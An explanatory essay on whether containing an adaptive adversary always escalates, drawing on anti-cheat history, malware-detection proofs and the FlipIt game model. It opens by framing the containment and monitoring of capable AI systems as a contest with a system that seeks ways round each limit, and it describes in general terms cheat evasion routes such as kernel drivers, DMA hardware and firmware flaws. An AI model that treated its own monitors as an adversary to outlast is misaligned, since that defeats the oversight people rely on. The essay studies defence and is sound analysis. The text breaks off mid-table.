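# Does containing an adaptive adversary always escalate? The evidence from game anti-cheat, malware defence and AI systems

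## The two contests and how to tell whether they escalate

Anti-cheat software is designed to stop players of online games from using cheats, which are software or hardware that give a player information or control that the game's rules don't allow. Anti-malware software is designed to stop malicious programs from stealing data, disrupting computers or holding files to ransom. Companies have worked on both problems for decades, and in both they face adaptive adversaries, who change their methods in response to the defence, for example by writing a new version of a cheat or virus when the old one is blocked.

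The makers of capable AI systems now have a similar worry. They want to contain those systems, which means limiting what a program can reach or do, whatever it intends, and to monitor them, which means watching their behaviour to detect and respond to violations. But if a system looks for a way round each limit, the limits may have to become tighter and more burdensome without end. That contest is too recent to have much of a record, but the contests over cheating and malware have long ones, and much of the evidence is public. Cheat sellers advertise on open websites, game companies publish monthly figures, and researchers test the products of both.

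### Who holds the machine

Most computer security assumes an honest user and a hostile outsider. *Software Protection* (Falcarin, Collberg and colleagues, 2011) instead considers the case where the attacker is the person operating the computer, whom researchers call the "man at the end". Encryption and firewalls protect messages travelling between computers. *A Taxonomy of Software Integrity Protection Techniques* explains that this protection stops at the machine on which the program runs, which the man at the end controls.

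A game cheater is a "man-at-the-end" attacker, meaning that he owns the computer and can switch off its safeguards. He installs the cheat on purpose, whereas a malware victim wants the attack to fail. The Rutgers course notes *Anti-Cheat Technology in Online Gaming* describe this as the main difference between the two fields: malware authors have to trick users, while anti-cheat makers have to deal with users who will help defeat the protection on their own systems. An antivirus company's customers therefore have a reason to agree when it asks them to install an update or accept a restriction. An anti-cheat company gets that cooperation only from honest players, and it has to inconvenience them to reach the dishonest ones.

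Because an attacker can examine and alter everything, Falcarin and colleagues did not expect any protected program to survive unharmed for long, and they saw the defender's job as constant renewal. On that view escalation is close to automatic. But the attacker they describe is stronger than the usual cheater. Collins, Poulopoulos and colleagues (2024) point out in *Anti-Cheat* that people who buy cheats run them on an ordinary copy of Windows, because a seller cannot easily distribute a modified operating system to a mass market. The anti-cheat program can carry Microsoft's digital signature, which shows who issued a piece of code and lets it run in the most powerful part of the system. The cheat has no such signature, so the cheater may have less power over his own machine than the game company does.

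### The layers of a computer

Much of the history of both contests is a movement from one layer of the computer to another. At the top are ordinary programs, such as a browser or the game itself, which run in isolation and must go through the operating system to reach anything outside their own memory. Below them is the kernel, the core of the operating system, which has far more power. Drivers, software that connects hardware to the operating system, often run there too. The first anti-cheat programs were ordinary programs. Cheat developers moved into the kernel, where a cheat can falsify the information an ordinary program gets from the system about what is running, and the game companies followed with their own drivers. Rutgers compares this with the earlier struggle between antivirus products and rootkits, which are malicious programs that hide by taking control of the system.

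Firmware stored on the motherboard starts the machine before the kernel loads. Code that runs at this stage can deceive everything that loads later, so the stage is valuable to both sides. Secure Boot, a firmware feature, blocks start-up code that lacks an accepted signature. A security chip called a Trusted Platform Module (TPM) supports attestation, a hardware-backed report that lets a remote server check what software a machine has started. Game companies have begun to require these features. During the test release of *Battlefield 6*, a shooter from Electronic Arts (EA), the share of players with Secure Boot switched on rose from 62.5% to 92.5%, according to a post, also titled *Battlefield 6*, by EA_Leeuw, one of the company's community managers. EA_Leeuw concedes that cheaters can get round Secure Boot, but argues that the attempt leaves traces.

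Two further layers lie outside the operating system. The first is attached hardware. A device plugged into the computer may read the game's memory or alter the player's input, and software on the machine can only partly observe it. The second is the remote server, which the game company owns and the cheater does not control. *A Systematic Review of Technical Defenses Against Software-Based Cheating* (Alangari and Alharbi, 2025) describes a small experiment with a simple guessing game. The player's computer worked out the result and reported it to the server, so one altered message was enough to win. The experimenter then redesigned the game so that the server calculated the result, and the same tampering had no effect. A server can also withhold the position of a hidden opponent, so that a cheat on the player's computer cannot reveal it.

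### Prevention, detection and punishment

A lock on a front door prevents a burglary, an alarm detects one, and a prison sentence punishes the burglar. The computer scientist Butler Lampson built his account of security on such comparisons. According to *Computer Security in the Real World* (Lampson, 2016), locks are adequate if criminals do not break in very often, and police and courts are adequate if they catch and punish enough of those who do. Lampson adds that security should interfere with daily life by less than the value of what people would otherwise lose.

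In games, prevention means that the cheat does not run or has nothing to exploit. Detection means that the company learns of the cheat, and punishment is usually a ban on the account or the computer. Detection does not always lead to prompt punishment. *Apex Legends*, another shooter published by EA, adopted the company's anti-cheat system, Javelin, in the autumn of 2026. Kicevski (2026), in *Apex Legends' Javelin Anti-Cheat Bans 51% More Cheaters and Speeds Up Enforcement*, reports that Javelin identified some blatant cheaters who then stayed in matches for up to four hours before anyone acted. An account ban also fails to stop a cheater who can easily open a new account, and the studio had issued 25,236 hardware bans aimed at people who did this.

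Game companies sometimes delay a ban on purpose, because an immediate ban would help the cheat's developer work out which behaviour was detected. The company accepts some spoiled matches now so that its detector keeps working for longer.

### Four ways a contest can go

The table separates four outcomes that are usually all called an "arms race", because the differences between them matter. The residual rate in the third row is the share of violations that still succeed once the defence is in place.

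| Outcome | Meaning | Observation that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Escalation | A repeated cycle in which each side's move makes the other adopt a costlier or more intrusive one | Several dated moves and replies, with cost or intrusion rising on both sides |
| Displacement | Attackers move to another route or target after one closes | Use of the closed route falls, and use of a neighbouring one rises soon afterwards |
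| Stabilisation | The contest continues, but the rate of successful attacks stays roughly level and low | A low residual rate that stays flat for years under one unchanged definition |
| Ending | A class of attack disappears or becomes negligible and does not return | Independent searchers find no working examples for years, although the motive to attack remains |

One contest can fit several rows, as *Battlefield 6* shows. EA publishes a Match Infection Rate, the percentage of matches that at least one cheater spoiled. According to EA's *Battlefield 6* update for May (2026), the rate was 5.61% on 11 May. The next day EA switched on several defences it had been holding back, and by 19 May the rate had fallen to 3.14%. Cheat developers then began faking compliance with the TPM requirement, which EA had been enforcing loosely to spare honest players with faulty motherboards. By the end of the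 month the rate was back up to 5.09%. The cheating had been displaced from one route to another, but the episode also became one turn of an escalation, because EA's answer was to enforce the TPM requirement strictly from late August.

Research on ordinary crime shows that displacement does not always happen and does not always cancel the gain when it does. *Assessing the extent of crime displacement and diffusion of benefits* (Guerette and Bower, 2017) reviewed 102 evaluations of projects that made particular crimes harder to commit, and found displacement in 26% of 574 observations. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, 27% showed the opposite effect, in which places or targets outside the project also became safer, and displacement tends to be smaller than the gain when it occurs. These figures may make software defences look more effective than they are, because a cheat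 developer can send a new method to every customer at once, whereas a burglar can use one only in his own burglaries.

Stabilisation is the easiest of the four to get wrong, because the success rate can stay flat while both sides work hard to adapt. Biologists face the same problem when they study bacteria and phages, the viruses that attack them. If each adaptation meets a counter-adaptation, *The evolution of bacterial resistance against bacteriophages in the horse chestnut phyllosphere* notes, comparing opponents from the same moment may show hardly any change over time. Biologists therefore use "time-shift" experiments, which test frozen samples from one date against opponents from earlier and later dates. *Phage-driven coevolution reveals trade-off between antibiotic and phage resistance in Salmonella anatum* treats a steady rise in resistance or infectivity from past to future as evidence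 of an escalating arms race, and peaks and dips as evidence of fluctuation. An arms race does not have to last. *Factors Affecting Phage–Bacteria Coevolution Dynamics* describes a laboratory contest in which resistance reduced the bacteria's fitness more and more, and the arms race gave way to fluctuation over some sixty rounds.

The equivalent for software would be to run last year's cheats against this year's defence, and this year's cheats against last year's defence. If the old cheats all fail and the new ones all work, both sides are still improving, even if the published cheating rate is level. A simpler check is whether the defender needs stronger measures to keep the rate level. If a game holds cheating at 2% with the same tools year after year, the contest has stabilised, but if it has to demand kernel access, then start-up checks, then new hardware to stay at 2%, the contest is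 still escalating.

### Why counting violations misleads

The most common figure in both fields is the number of violations the defender caught. It equals the number of violations multiplied by the chance of catching each one, and the defender usually knows neither. Suppose a game has 10,000 cheaters and its developer bans half of them, or 5,000. The next year, it bans 2,500. Perhaps half the cheaters gave up and 2,500 remain uncaught, or perhaps all 10,000 stayed and learned to hide, so the chance of detection fell to a quarter and 7,500 remain uncaught.

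A rising number of bans is no easier to interpret. The 51% increase in bans in *Apex Legends* followed a change of detector, so it may reflect better detection of the same number of cheaters. It does not by itself show that matches became fairer. Some of the banned players were also innocent, and the studio reversed about 1,000 of these mistaken bans.

Doping in sport suggests how large the error can be. *Erythropoiesis-Targeted Doping in Sports* reports that 0.5% of drug tests at the 2011 World Championships in Athletics were positive, while an anonymous survey of the athletes put doping over the previous year at 43.6%. In *Hidden figures*, Petróczi, Cruyff and colleagues (2022) reported that a second anonymous survey at the same event, using another method, put it at 21.2%. They estimated that about 32% of respondents had not followed the second survey's instructions, and they warn against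 assuming that the higher figure must be nearer the truth. A drug test and a question about the past twelve months do not measure quite the same thing, but both survey estimates are more than forty times the rate of positive tests, and one is about twice the other.

EA has tried to improve on a ban count by estimating an infection rate that includes suspected cheaters as well as confirmed ones. Including suspects is its answer to an objection from players, taken up in PC Gamer's *Battlefield 6 explains how its Javelin anticheat system works*, that nobody can know the rate when the most successful cheaters are never found. But who counts as a suspect changes as detection changes. EA's *Battlefield 6* update for January (2026) reports a rise from 2.38% to 3.60% over that month and attributes it partly to better detection of six "stealth" cheats. EA also revises old figures, and within two months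 it cut its estimate for 31 December from 3.09% to 2.28%. In August, EA's *Battlefield 6* update for Season 4 (2026) disclosed that the rate had been climbing because players were reporting skilled opponents, many of them in vehicles, who had done nothing wrong. EA changed the definition to filter such players out.

So it is hard to say what happened to cheating in *Battlefield 6* over its first year. The rate was about 2% in the week after launch and 6.59% at the end of June. Kicevski (2026), in *Battlefield 6 Javelin Anti-Cheat Blocked 439,945 Cheat Attempts in September*, gives a range of 3.27% to 3.64% for September, under the new definition. Blocked attempts rose from 226,592 in June to 439,945 in September. The defence may have been blocking more and letting less through, but the change of definition accounts for an unknown part of the fall in the rate, and one month of level figures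 is far too little to establish that the rate had stabilised.

### Measures that hold up better

Some evidence does not depend on the defender catching anyone. Sellers still have to find buyers for cheats that escape detection, so outsiders can see the cheats' prices and availability. If a defence makes cheats harder to build and maintain, prices should rise and products should spend more time out of service. Independent tests have the further advantage that the testers know how many attempts they made, a number that ban counts leave out. For eleven games, Collins and colleagues compared shop prices and sellers' status pages with the results of their own tests.

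Prices are an imperfect measure because they also respond to competition and to what customers can afford, and a cheat shared among a few friends has no public price. Tests cover only the attacks the testers thought of. Collins and colleagues did not run commercial cheats in live games, so a defence that relies on recognising known cheats would score worse in their tests than it does in practice, and a deliberately delayed ban can look like a failure to detect the cheat.

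Estimates of cheat availability depend heavily on the measure used. In the first weeks after the launch of *Battlefield 6*, EA_Leeuw reported that 183 of 190 cheat products and sellers, or 96.3%, had announced failures, detections or downtime. EA's *Battlefield 6* update for June (2026) gives a similar figure of 107 of 112, or 95.5%, although the published infection rate had more than tripled between the two reports. False reports against good players inflated the later infection rate, but the sellers' figure is also very coarse, since a seller with one broken feature counts the same as one that has shut down. A better measure would be the number of hours each cheat works, recorded by someone outside the company.

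## What proofs and game models say about endless contests

Measurements show how a contest has gone so far, but whether it has to continue is partly a theoretical question. Computer scientists, biologists and economists have all worked on versions of that question. One result from the 1980s sounds like a proof that defenders can never win, but most of the other results describe conditions under which a contest settles down or stops.

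### Why no detector can be perfect

The computer scientist Fred Cohen demonstrated an early computer virus to a security seminar in November 1983. Cohen (1987), in *Computer Viruses*, defined a virus as a program that infects others, which means that it alters them so that they carry a copy of it, possibly a changed one. He then considered whether anyone could write a detector that examines any program and always determines correctly whether it is a virus. His proof that nobody can runs as follows:

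1. Suppose that such a detector exists. It is a program, so other programs can run it.
2. Imagine a new program that runs the detector on its own code.
3. The new program then does the opposite of what the detector predicts. If the detector reports a virus, the program infects nothing. If the detector reports an innocent program, it infects others.
4. The detector is wrong either way, which contradicts the assumption that it is always right. So it cannot exist.

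Faster computers and cleverer detectors do not change this argument. It also applies to cheats, since a program could in principle run an anti-cheat scanner on itself and cheat only if the scanner cleared it. Watching what programs do instead of reading their code does not help either, because, as Cohen pointed out, viruses use the same system services as legitimate software. A compiler, which turns a programmer's text into a working program, meets his definition of a virus when it compiles a new version of itself.

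In Cohen's proof, each detector fails on a program designed to defeat it, but Cohen thought that some detector would work against any particular virus. In *An Undetectable Computer Virus* (2000), David Chess and Steve White of IBM proved that for some viruses, no detector can catch every version without ever flagging an innocent program. Their hypothetical virus changes part of its code as it spreads, as real "polymorphic" viruses do, and the changing part can be any program, including any detector. Whichever detector the defender picks, some possible version of the virus contains it and does the opposite of what it predicts. This holds even if the defender has a copy of the virus and understands it completely.

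So a company that relies only on recognising bad programs can never build a final detector, because every detector it releases has a gap that somebody could in principle find.

But the proofs rule out only detectors that never miss a virus and never flag a harmless program. A scanner that blocks every program it does not recognise will miss no unfamiliar virus, but it will also produce many false positives. In Chess and White's case, the false positives could be limited to programs that contain the virus's code but never spread it, and few users would mind losing those. The proofs also don't cover how long an attacker needs to find a gap, or how much damage he can do through it. Evans (2017), in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*, writes that "impossible doesn't mean hopeless" and recommends aiming for solutions that work well in practice.

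Cohen himself expected something like stabilisation, though he had no measurements to support this. He suggested that defenders look for events that are rare in normal use and raise an alarm when there are too many. An attacker who knew the threshold could stay below it, but the defender could keep changing it to make it hard to learn. He wrote that the two sides could go back and forth like this while infections stayed rare enough that an undetected virus would spread slowly, without much interference with legitimate work.

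### Stopping spread without detecting anything

Cohen also showed that a virus can spread through a whole system only if users share information, recipients can pass it on, and their computers can run it as a program. Restricting any one of these limits the spread, even if nobody detects the virus.

Cohen concluded that complete isolation, with no sharing at all, was the only provably safe policy at the time. A milder policy limits how many times users can share a file. Each file carries a count of its shares, and the system refuses any file whose count is above the limit. If the limit is one, a user can accept a file from a friend without worrying about whom the friend trusts. The third option is to restrict what the computer does with the information it receives. A virus can't infect anything through a mail system that can only display messages and is cut off from everything else on the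 machine.

All of these make a system less useful, and Cohen argued that the loss tends to grow. Tracing exactly where information has flowed takes too much computing time to be practical, so a real system has to estimate, and a cautious one will sometimes block a harmless file. As these errors accumulate, he argued, the system becomes harder to use for sharing and drifts towards full isolation. This resembles escalation, but it can happen without an attacker doing anything.

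His experiments also showed that a limit on information flow works only against the flow it was designed to stop. On a Unix computer, his test virus gained every system privilege in under an hour in each of five trials, and once in under five minutes. He then tried a machine whose security policy kept secret information from flowing down to people with lower clearance. The virus moved from a lower level to a higher one without breaking any rules, because the policy allowed information to flow up.

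Partial isolation can leave a system useful, though. Cohen measured sharing on a few systems and found that a small number of users accounted for most of it. On one of them, a virus starting from a system account would reach 160 users on average, about a minute after they logged in. From an ordinary account, it would reach 24 and take ten hours. He suggested simple changes of procedure that he estimated would slow an attack by several orders of magnitude without making the system less useful.

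Cheats do not need to spread, so this kind of isolation does not help a game company much. The equivalent for games is a server that withholds the position of a hidden opponent.

### What biologists mean by an arms race

Cohen compared the contest between viruses and defences to evolution, and thought the eventual outcome would be unclear in all but the simplest cases. Biologists already had a theory of such contests. In *Arms races between and within species* (1979), Dawkins and Krebs describe how an adaptation in one species, such as a predator, can change which traits help another species, such as its prey, to survive. The prey then adapts, which puts new pressure on the predator. If this continues in both directions, the result may be runaway escalation.

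An arms race may also end, and Dawkins and Krebs describe several possible outcomes. One species may drive the other to extinction. One may reach its best possible design and so prevent the other from reaching its own. Both may settle at a point where neither gains from a small change, as flowers and bees have done. Or the race may cycle without reaching a stable end. Only the first outcome corresponds to ending a class of attack. The second and third are closer to stabilisation, and a cycle can involve endless change without either side needing more resources over the long run.

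Which side gets ahead depends partly on what each has to lose. Wiktionary's entry for *life-dinner principle* quotes the two biologists' version of a line from Aesop, which says that the rabbit outruns the fox because the rabbit runs for its life and the fox only for its dinner. A fox that fails can hunt again, so slow foxes leave more descendants than slow rabbits do. Sometimes the attacker has more to lose. Frozen Evolution, a website on evolutionary biology, explains that this is usually true of a parasite, because its host generally survives an infection in a weakened state.

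A cheat seller's position is like the parasite's. The seller's whole income may depend on one working product, while the game company loses only a little from each cheater, at least until there are so many that honest players leave. By this reasoning, sellers should adapt faster than game companies.

The principle is only a rough guide. McLean, Herberstein and Kokko (2024) modelled it mathematically in *Asymmetric arms races between predators and prey* and found that the side with more at stake does not always come out ahead. One counteracting effect is the "rare-enemy principle", by which prey that seldom meet a particular predator are under little pressure to evolve defences against it. Computer owners who have never had an infection similarly have little reason to put up with an inconvenient defence.

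Companies also have foresight, which evolution lacks. EA, for example, held back several defences for *Battlefield 6* and switched them on together. Enquist, Arak and colleagues (2002) warn about using game theory to predict where a contest will settle. They argue that animals in many contests spend much of their time away from any equilibrium, and that the strategies seen at a given moment are often stages in a continuing race.

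### A game of secret takeovers

A game model can still show what would make an attacker give up. *FlipIt* (van Dijk, Juels and colleagues, 2013) describes a contest between an attacker and a defender for control of one resource, such as a password or a server. Either can take control at any time by paying a fixed cost. For example, the attacker might steal a password, and the defender might change it. Neither side sees the other's moves as they happen, so the defender may not know she has lost control.

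Each side's score is the fraction of time it controls the resource, minus what it spends on moves:

score = share of time in control − (cost of a move × moves per hour)

The cost is measured in hours of control. A takeover that costs 5 hours is worthwhile to the attacker only if he then keeps the resource for more than 5 hours.

Suppose the defender resets the resource every 8 hours and the attacker does not know when. His takeover is equally likely to fall at any moment between two resets, so on average he keeps control for half the interval, or 4 hours. If he needs 5 hours of control to make up for the effort of a takeover, he does best to quit. If the defender resets only every 12 hours, the attacker averages 6 hours of control, so he returns. The dividing line is a reset interval of twice the break-even time, which here is 10 hours.

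If the attacker can learn when the resets happen, he can strike immediately after each one and keep control for almost the whole interval. Van Dijk and colleagues consider it realistic that he could learn this, since someone with a stolen password can keep trying it and notice when it stops working. The table shows his average profit or loss per takeover, still at a cost of 5 hours.

| Defender resets | Attacker with random timing | Attacker who knows the schedule |
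|---|---|---|
| Every 4 hours | Loses 3 hours and quits | Loses 1 hour and quits |
| Every 8 hours | Loses 1 hour and quits | Gains 3 hours and stays |
| Every 12 hours | Gains 1 hour and returns | Gains 7 hours and stays |

An 8-hour schedule therefore either drives the attacker out completely or gives him nearly permanent control, depending on what he knows. Even when the timing is random, a defender who saves a little on resets can lose control for more than half the time. If she resets slightly more often than every 10 hours, the attacker gets nothing. If she resets every 12 hours, his best reply according to the paper's formulas is a takeover about every 11 hours, which gives him control about 54% of the time.

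A defender who fears that the attacker will learn her schedule can reset at random moments. If the chance of a reset in the next minute never depends on how long ago the last one was, knowing when the last reset happened doesn't help the attacker. He still quits only if the average interval is 5 hours or less, so random timing doesn't let her drive him out with fewer resets, but it does reduce the damage if he stays. With random resets every 8 hours on average, the formulas give him control about 42% of the time, compared with nearly all of the time under a fixed 8-hour schedule.

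None of this involves escalation. Suppose each reset deducts one hour of control from the defender's score and the attacker's timing is random. If both sides choose their rates without knowing the other's, the model has an equilibrium in which the defender resets every 10 hours and the attacker strikes once every 50. The contest then stabilises with the attacker controlling the resource 10% of the time and making no profit. If the defender can publicly commit to resetting slightly more often than every 10 hours, the attacker gives up, and her score rises from 80% to almost 90%.

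Both results depend on resets having a low cost. Against an attacker who learns when resets happen, a defender who resets at random times should reset often enough to drive him out only if a reset costs less than 0.854 times as much as a takeover, or about 4.3 hours in this example. Above that, the defender does better to reset less often and accept some attacks. Van Dijk and colleagues therefore recommend lowering the cost of resets, for instance by running services on virtual machines, simulated computers that a company can quickly rebuild from a clean copy.

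### Attacks that do not pay

FlipIt has one attacker and one target, but most criminals on the internet have millions of possible targets. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), by Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley of Microsoft, examines what difference that makes and tries to explain why most internet users come to no harm in a given year. Security experts often assume that a user is only as safe as his weakest defence. Since almost everyone has some weakness, that assumption implies that almost everyone should be a victim.

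Their explanation is that a mass attack has to make a profit on average across everyone the attacker tries. Their example is a bank customer who uses his dog's name as a password. An attacker who knew the name could empty the account. But the attacker does not know which customers use their dogs' names, and learning the names of a million dogs would cost far more than he could take from the few accounts those names would open.

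This can protect people who have no defence. Suppose, using invented numbers, that finding the name of a customer's dog costs $1, that the name opens one account in 250, and that each of those accounts yields $500. The attacker earns $2 for every $1 he spends. If half of the vulnerable customers choose better passwords, he only breaks even and may as well stop. The other half are still vulnerable, but nobody has a financial reason to attack them.

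*Plight of the Targeted Attacker* (Roitzsch, 2010), a set of slides, presents figures that an earlier paper by Herley took from a real spam campaign. The spammers sent 350 million emails and made $2,800. Someone who spent an hour on each victim at the minimum wage could reach only 386 people for the same money. Addressing each message personally might have raised the response by a factor of 4.5, but would have been profitable only if it added less than $0.00002 to the cost of each email. Roitzsch concludes that attacks on this scale must be entirely automatic.

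That conclusion depends on what automation can do, and language models can now write a personal message without human labour. An attack that was unprofitable in 2010 may be profitable today, even though defences have not weakened. If an attack is absent because it is unprofitable, defenders cannot assume it will stay absent.

The argument also fits malware better than cheats, because a criminal has to search for profitable victims, while a cheat seller's customers come to him. The seller can spread the cost of one program over all his customers, so a defence stops him only if it raises that cost above what they will together pay.

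### When costs change and attackers do not want money

FlipIt's most important simplification is that every takeover costs the same. In practice, an attacker may need months to find a flaw and only minutes to use it again. Suppose the takeover in the example costs 5 hours the first time and 1 hour after that. To drive out even an attacker with random timing, the defender must then reset more often than every 2 hours. If each reset still costs her an hour, she spends more than half the value of the resource on protecting it. If the cost of a repeat takeover falls to half an hour, the resets needed to drive the attacker out cost more than the resource is worth.

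Escalation can arise in a model that otherwise settles if the attacker's costs keep falling, because the defender then has to move faster and faster. She can raise the attacker's costs by repairing the flaw when she resets, so that the next takeover requires a new one. The long-run result depends on whose costs fall faster, which the model cannot predict because it takes costs as given.

The players also cannot split control of the resource, as *BG-FlipIn* (2025) notes, whereas a cheater in an online game may spoil one match while thousands of others go on normally. Later researchers have relaxed several of the original rules. *FlipThem* extends the game to several resources, and mentions versions in which players can check who is in control before moving, or in which the attacker's moves take time.

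The other large assumption is that the attacker is rational and stops when he is losing. Someone who cheats for status, or a government that wants a particular secret, may continue at a financial loss. FlipIt can partly allow for this, because it measures costs against the value of control. If a spy values each hour of control ten times as highly as a thief does, and the thief needs 5 hours of control to recover the cost of a takeover, the spy needs only half an hour. The defender can drive out the thief by resetting every 8 hours, but she must reset more than once an hour to drive out the spy, even if he does not know her schedule. Florêncio and Herley's argument does not apply to the spy, because he has chosen his victim and does not need to make a profit on a million others.

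Even a rational attacker may be harder to predict than the worked example suggests. Van Dijk and colleagues solved games in which the defender follows a pattern fixed in advance, but left open the case where both sides adapt to what they learn, which they called the most challenging. *QFlip* (2019) replaces one player with a program that learns when to move, but tests it only against opponents whose timing follows set distributions. Contests over cheats and malware belong to the unsolved case, because both sides watch each other and change their methods.

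## Case history: anti-cheat software from 2000 to 2026

Over about 26 years of public anti-cheat history, cheats moved from the game program to the kernel, and then to places that Windows only partly controls, such as attached hardware and the firmware that starts the computer. Defenders followed them to most of these places. The stages in the table overlap, and none of these kinds of cheat has disappeared completely.

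| Period | Where cheats worked | What defenders did | What it cost honest players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around 2000 | The game program itself | Made the server check each action | Sometimes a slower response |
| 2000 to 2005 | Programs running beside the game | Scanned the computer for known cheats | Privacy |
| By 2014 | The kernel | Installed drivers, some of which ran from start-up | Privacy, and conflicts with other software |
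| By 2025 | Attached hardware and start-up firmware | Required security chips, start-up checks and firmware updates | Time, and sometimes access to the game |
| By 2025 | Programs that read the screen | Analysed players' input and behaviour | A risk of false accusations |

### From altered games to program scanners

The simplest way to cheat was to alter the game program on one's own computer. In many early online games, each player's computer reported what had happened, and the server passed the report to the other players. Phillip Koskinas leads anti-cheat work at Riot Games, which makes the strategy game *League of Legends* and the shooter *Valorant*. In *How You Can Win Games and Reclaim Taskbar Space* (2026), he recalls that this kind of cheating was still fairly easy almost two decades ago.

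Game studios responded by having the server simulate the match and reject anything impossible, such as teleporting or unlimited ammunition. Alangari and Alharbi note that this takes more computing power and more messages between player and server, which can slow a fast game if the company has too few servers. But the company pays for most of this and doesn't need to inspect anyone's computer.

However, a server cannot reject an action that is possible, and a program that aims for the player sends the same kind of message as a player who aims well. To find such programs, companies began searching players' computers. PunkBuster appeared in 2000. Valve, the company behind *Counter-Strike*, released Valve Anti-Cheat (VAC) in 2002, and Blizzard was using Warden in *World of Warcraft* by 2005. Much like antivirus scanners, all three looked for signatures, which are known patterns that identify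 particular programs.

Honest players lost some privacy. In 2005 the security researcher Greg Hoglund found that Warden read the titles of the windows open on players' screens, which can reveal what web page or message they are reading. VAC caused similar alarm in 2014, when players learned that it checked their computers' records of internet addresses. Gabe Newell, Valve's president, explained on Reddit that VAC was looking for the servers that some cheats contacted to confirm that the customer had paid. He added that the check had worked for only 13 days before the cheat makers got round it, which he said was fairly typical.

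Riot tried to gain more time by encrypting the *League of Legends* program, so that cheat developers would have to work out again how it functioned. */dev* (2020), which Koskinas wrote under the screen name mirageofpenguins, reports that 4.4% of ranked games contained a cheater in April 2016, and 0.0% in the first week of encryption, in June 2018. Riot expected the most common cheats to take six months to work again, but they took about 85 days.

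Cheating did not return to its old level, though. In 2019 fewer than 0.25% of ranked games had a cheater, and the number of computers used for cheating barely changed that year. Riot did this without a kernel driver, which it added to *League of Legends* only in 2024. So cheating can fall a long way without the most intrusive defence, at least in a game where bans come quickly and the large cheat sellers have stopped trying to avoid detection.

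### Into the kernel

By the time of Newell's post, some cheats were running in the kernel, and anti-cheat companies installed their own drivers there to find them. BattlEye and Easy Anti-Cheat, which many studios license, both came to rely on a kernel driver. According to Alangari and Alharbi, when Collins and colleagues tested the defences of eleven games, only *Valorant* and *Fortnite* consistently stopped or detected most of the attacks, and both use kernel drivers. Many kernel attacks succeeded against scanners that had no kernel driver.

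Riot went further in 2020 with Vanguard, the anti-cheat system it built for *Valorant*. Its driver started with the computer and kept running whether or not anyone was playing. The backlash was immediate. secret.club's *Why anti-cheat software utilize kernel drivers* (2020) pointed out that rival products also ran in the kernel but had not provoked the same anger. One difference, according to PC Gamer's *You can finally turn Riot's Vanguard anti-cheat off*, was that other games' drivers stopped when the game did.

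Dorner and Klausner (2024), in *If It Looks Like a Rootkit and Deceives Like a Rootkit*, compared four anti-cheat drivers with malicious rootkits on seven features, such as starting with the operating system, sending information out of the computer and being hard to remove. They classed Vanguard and the driver of FACEIT, a platform for competitive play, as rootkit-like because both had at least four of these features. BattlEye and Easy Anti-Cheat scored lower. The cut-off of four is arbitrary, and the scores measure what a program can do, not whether its maker has misused it.

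Anti-cheat drivers also conflicted with each other. Games that used Easy Anti-Cheat would not start while BattlEye's driver was running. FACEIT told players to switch off memory integrity, a Windows feature that keeps unapproved code out of the kernel. Switching it off gave players fairer matches but made their computers easier to infect.

Anti-cheat software also raises legal problems. Alangari and Alharbi describe an analysis of European privacy law in which Greidanus argues that an anti-cheat program generally needs the player's informed consent to search outside the game. He found that most games mention such searches only vaguely in their terms.

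### Around the operating system

Once the defenders had drivers in the kernel, some cheaters looked for methods that avoided it. In *Vanguard hits new ‘Bans-Per-Second’ record* (2025), Koskinas reported that by January 2025 *Valorant* cheaters in North America had moved to expensive attached hardware, while those in Brazil had moved to "pixelbots", programs that read the picture on the screen and aim or fire for the player. He attributed the Brazilian shift to Vanguard itself, which had made cheats inside the game's memory less practical. European cheaters had gone back to the kernel, where he considered them easy to catch. This is displacement, and its direction depended on what people in each region could afford.

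The hardware cheats use a card that reads the game's memory without going through Windows, a technique called direct memory access (DMA). They can show the player where every opponent is. Modern computers have a component called the input-output memory management unit (IOMMU), which limits the memory that each attached device can reach.

In 2025 Riot discovered that this protection did not always work. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability in UEFI firmware modules prevents IOMMU initialization on some UEFI-based motherboards* (2025) confirmed the flaw on 17 December. On some boards from ASUS, Gigabyte, MSI and ASRock, the firmware reported that the protection was on when it had not started properly. A cheat could use this gap to get into the system before Windows loaded. CERT/CC, which coordinates warnings about security flaws, had notified the four manufacturers in August, so owners waited about four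 months for a public warning. By then the manufacturers had begun releasing fixes, but not all at the same time.

Mohamed Al-Sharifi, one of the two Riot employees whom CERT/CC credited with the discovery, announced Riot's response that December. If an account or machine showed suspicious hardware behaviour or statistical anomalies, Vanguard would refuse to start *Valorant* until the owner switched on the missing protections or updated the motherboard's firmware. Al-Sharifi acknowledged that a restricted player was not necessarily under suspicion, since the player's computer might only be set up too much like a cheater's. An honest player could therefore lose access to the game because of a motherboard manufacturer's mistake. Riot was also considering the same requirement for everyone in the highest ranks.

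The next step came on 19 May 2026. PC Gamer's *Riot taunts would-be hackers using physical hardware to cheat* (2026) quotes a post reporting that a Vanguard update had blocked most DMA devices of one common type. The article links the update to the firmware repairs of late 2025. Riot publicly congratulated the devices' owners on their "brand new $6k paperweight". Many players took this to mean Vanguard was destroying people's computers.

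According to Windows Central's *Congrats to the owners of a brand new $6k paperweight* (2026), some users said that their devices no longer worked even after they removed Vanguard, unless they reinstalled Windows. Riot replied that the software damages nothing and uses the IOMMU to block the devices, which work again when the owner turns that protection off. Riot's games require the protection, so the devices remain useless for cheating in them. Riot also said that the update affects only systems that try to use DMA cheat devices (Sheep Esports, 2026). Some players still worried about false positives, for which Riot's statement gave no figure.

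Other cheats load from start-up firmware, which Secure Boot is meant to prevent. *Valorant* requires Secure Boot on Windows 11 but *League of Legends* does not, and Koskinas reports that these cheats are more popular in *League of Legends*. Both games use the same anti-cheat system, so the difference suggests that the requirement works, although the two games also attract different kinds of cheating.

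Requirements like these also tie a player to his hardware. *League of Legends 2026 Requirements Stay Low, but Windows Needs TPM 2.0* (Kicevski, 2026) reports that old computers can still run the game, but Windows users need a TPM 2.0 security chip. Each chip contains a permanent key, which Riot can ban. When the chip is part of the processor, a cheater has to replace the whole processor to escape the ban. *Valorant player claims to have inherited hardware ban through secondhand CPU* (Litchfield, 2026) describes a complaint from a player who believed he had bought a banned processor. Koskinas disputed parts of the story. Even if the player was wrong, tying bans more closely to hardware increases the risk to its next owner.

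### What Riot reported in June 2026

In June 2026 Koskinas reported that cheaters affected about 0.7% of ranked PC matches in *League of Legends* and *Valorant* combined. He showed the share of each kind of cheat in a chart, but stated a figure for only one of them.

| Kind of cheat | Where it works | What Koskinas reports |
|---|---|---|
| Internal | The game's own memory | Less than about 10% of affected matches |
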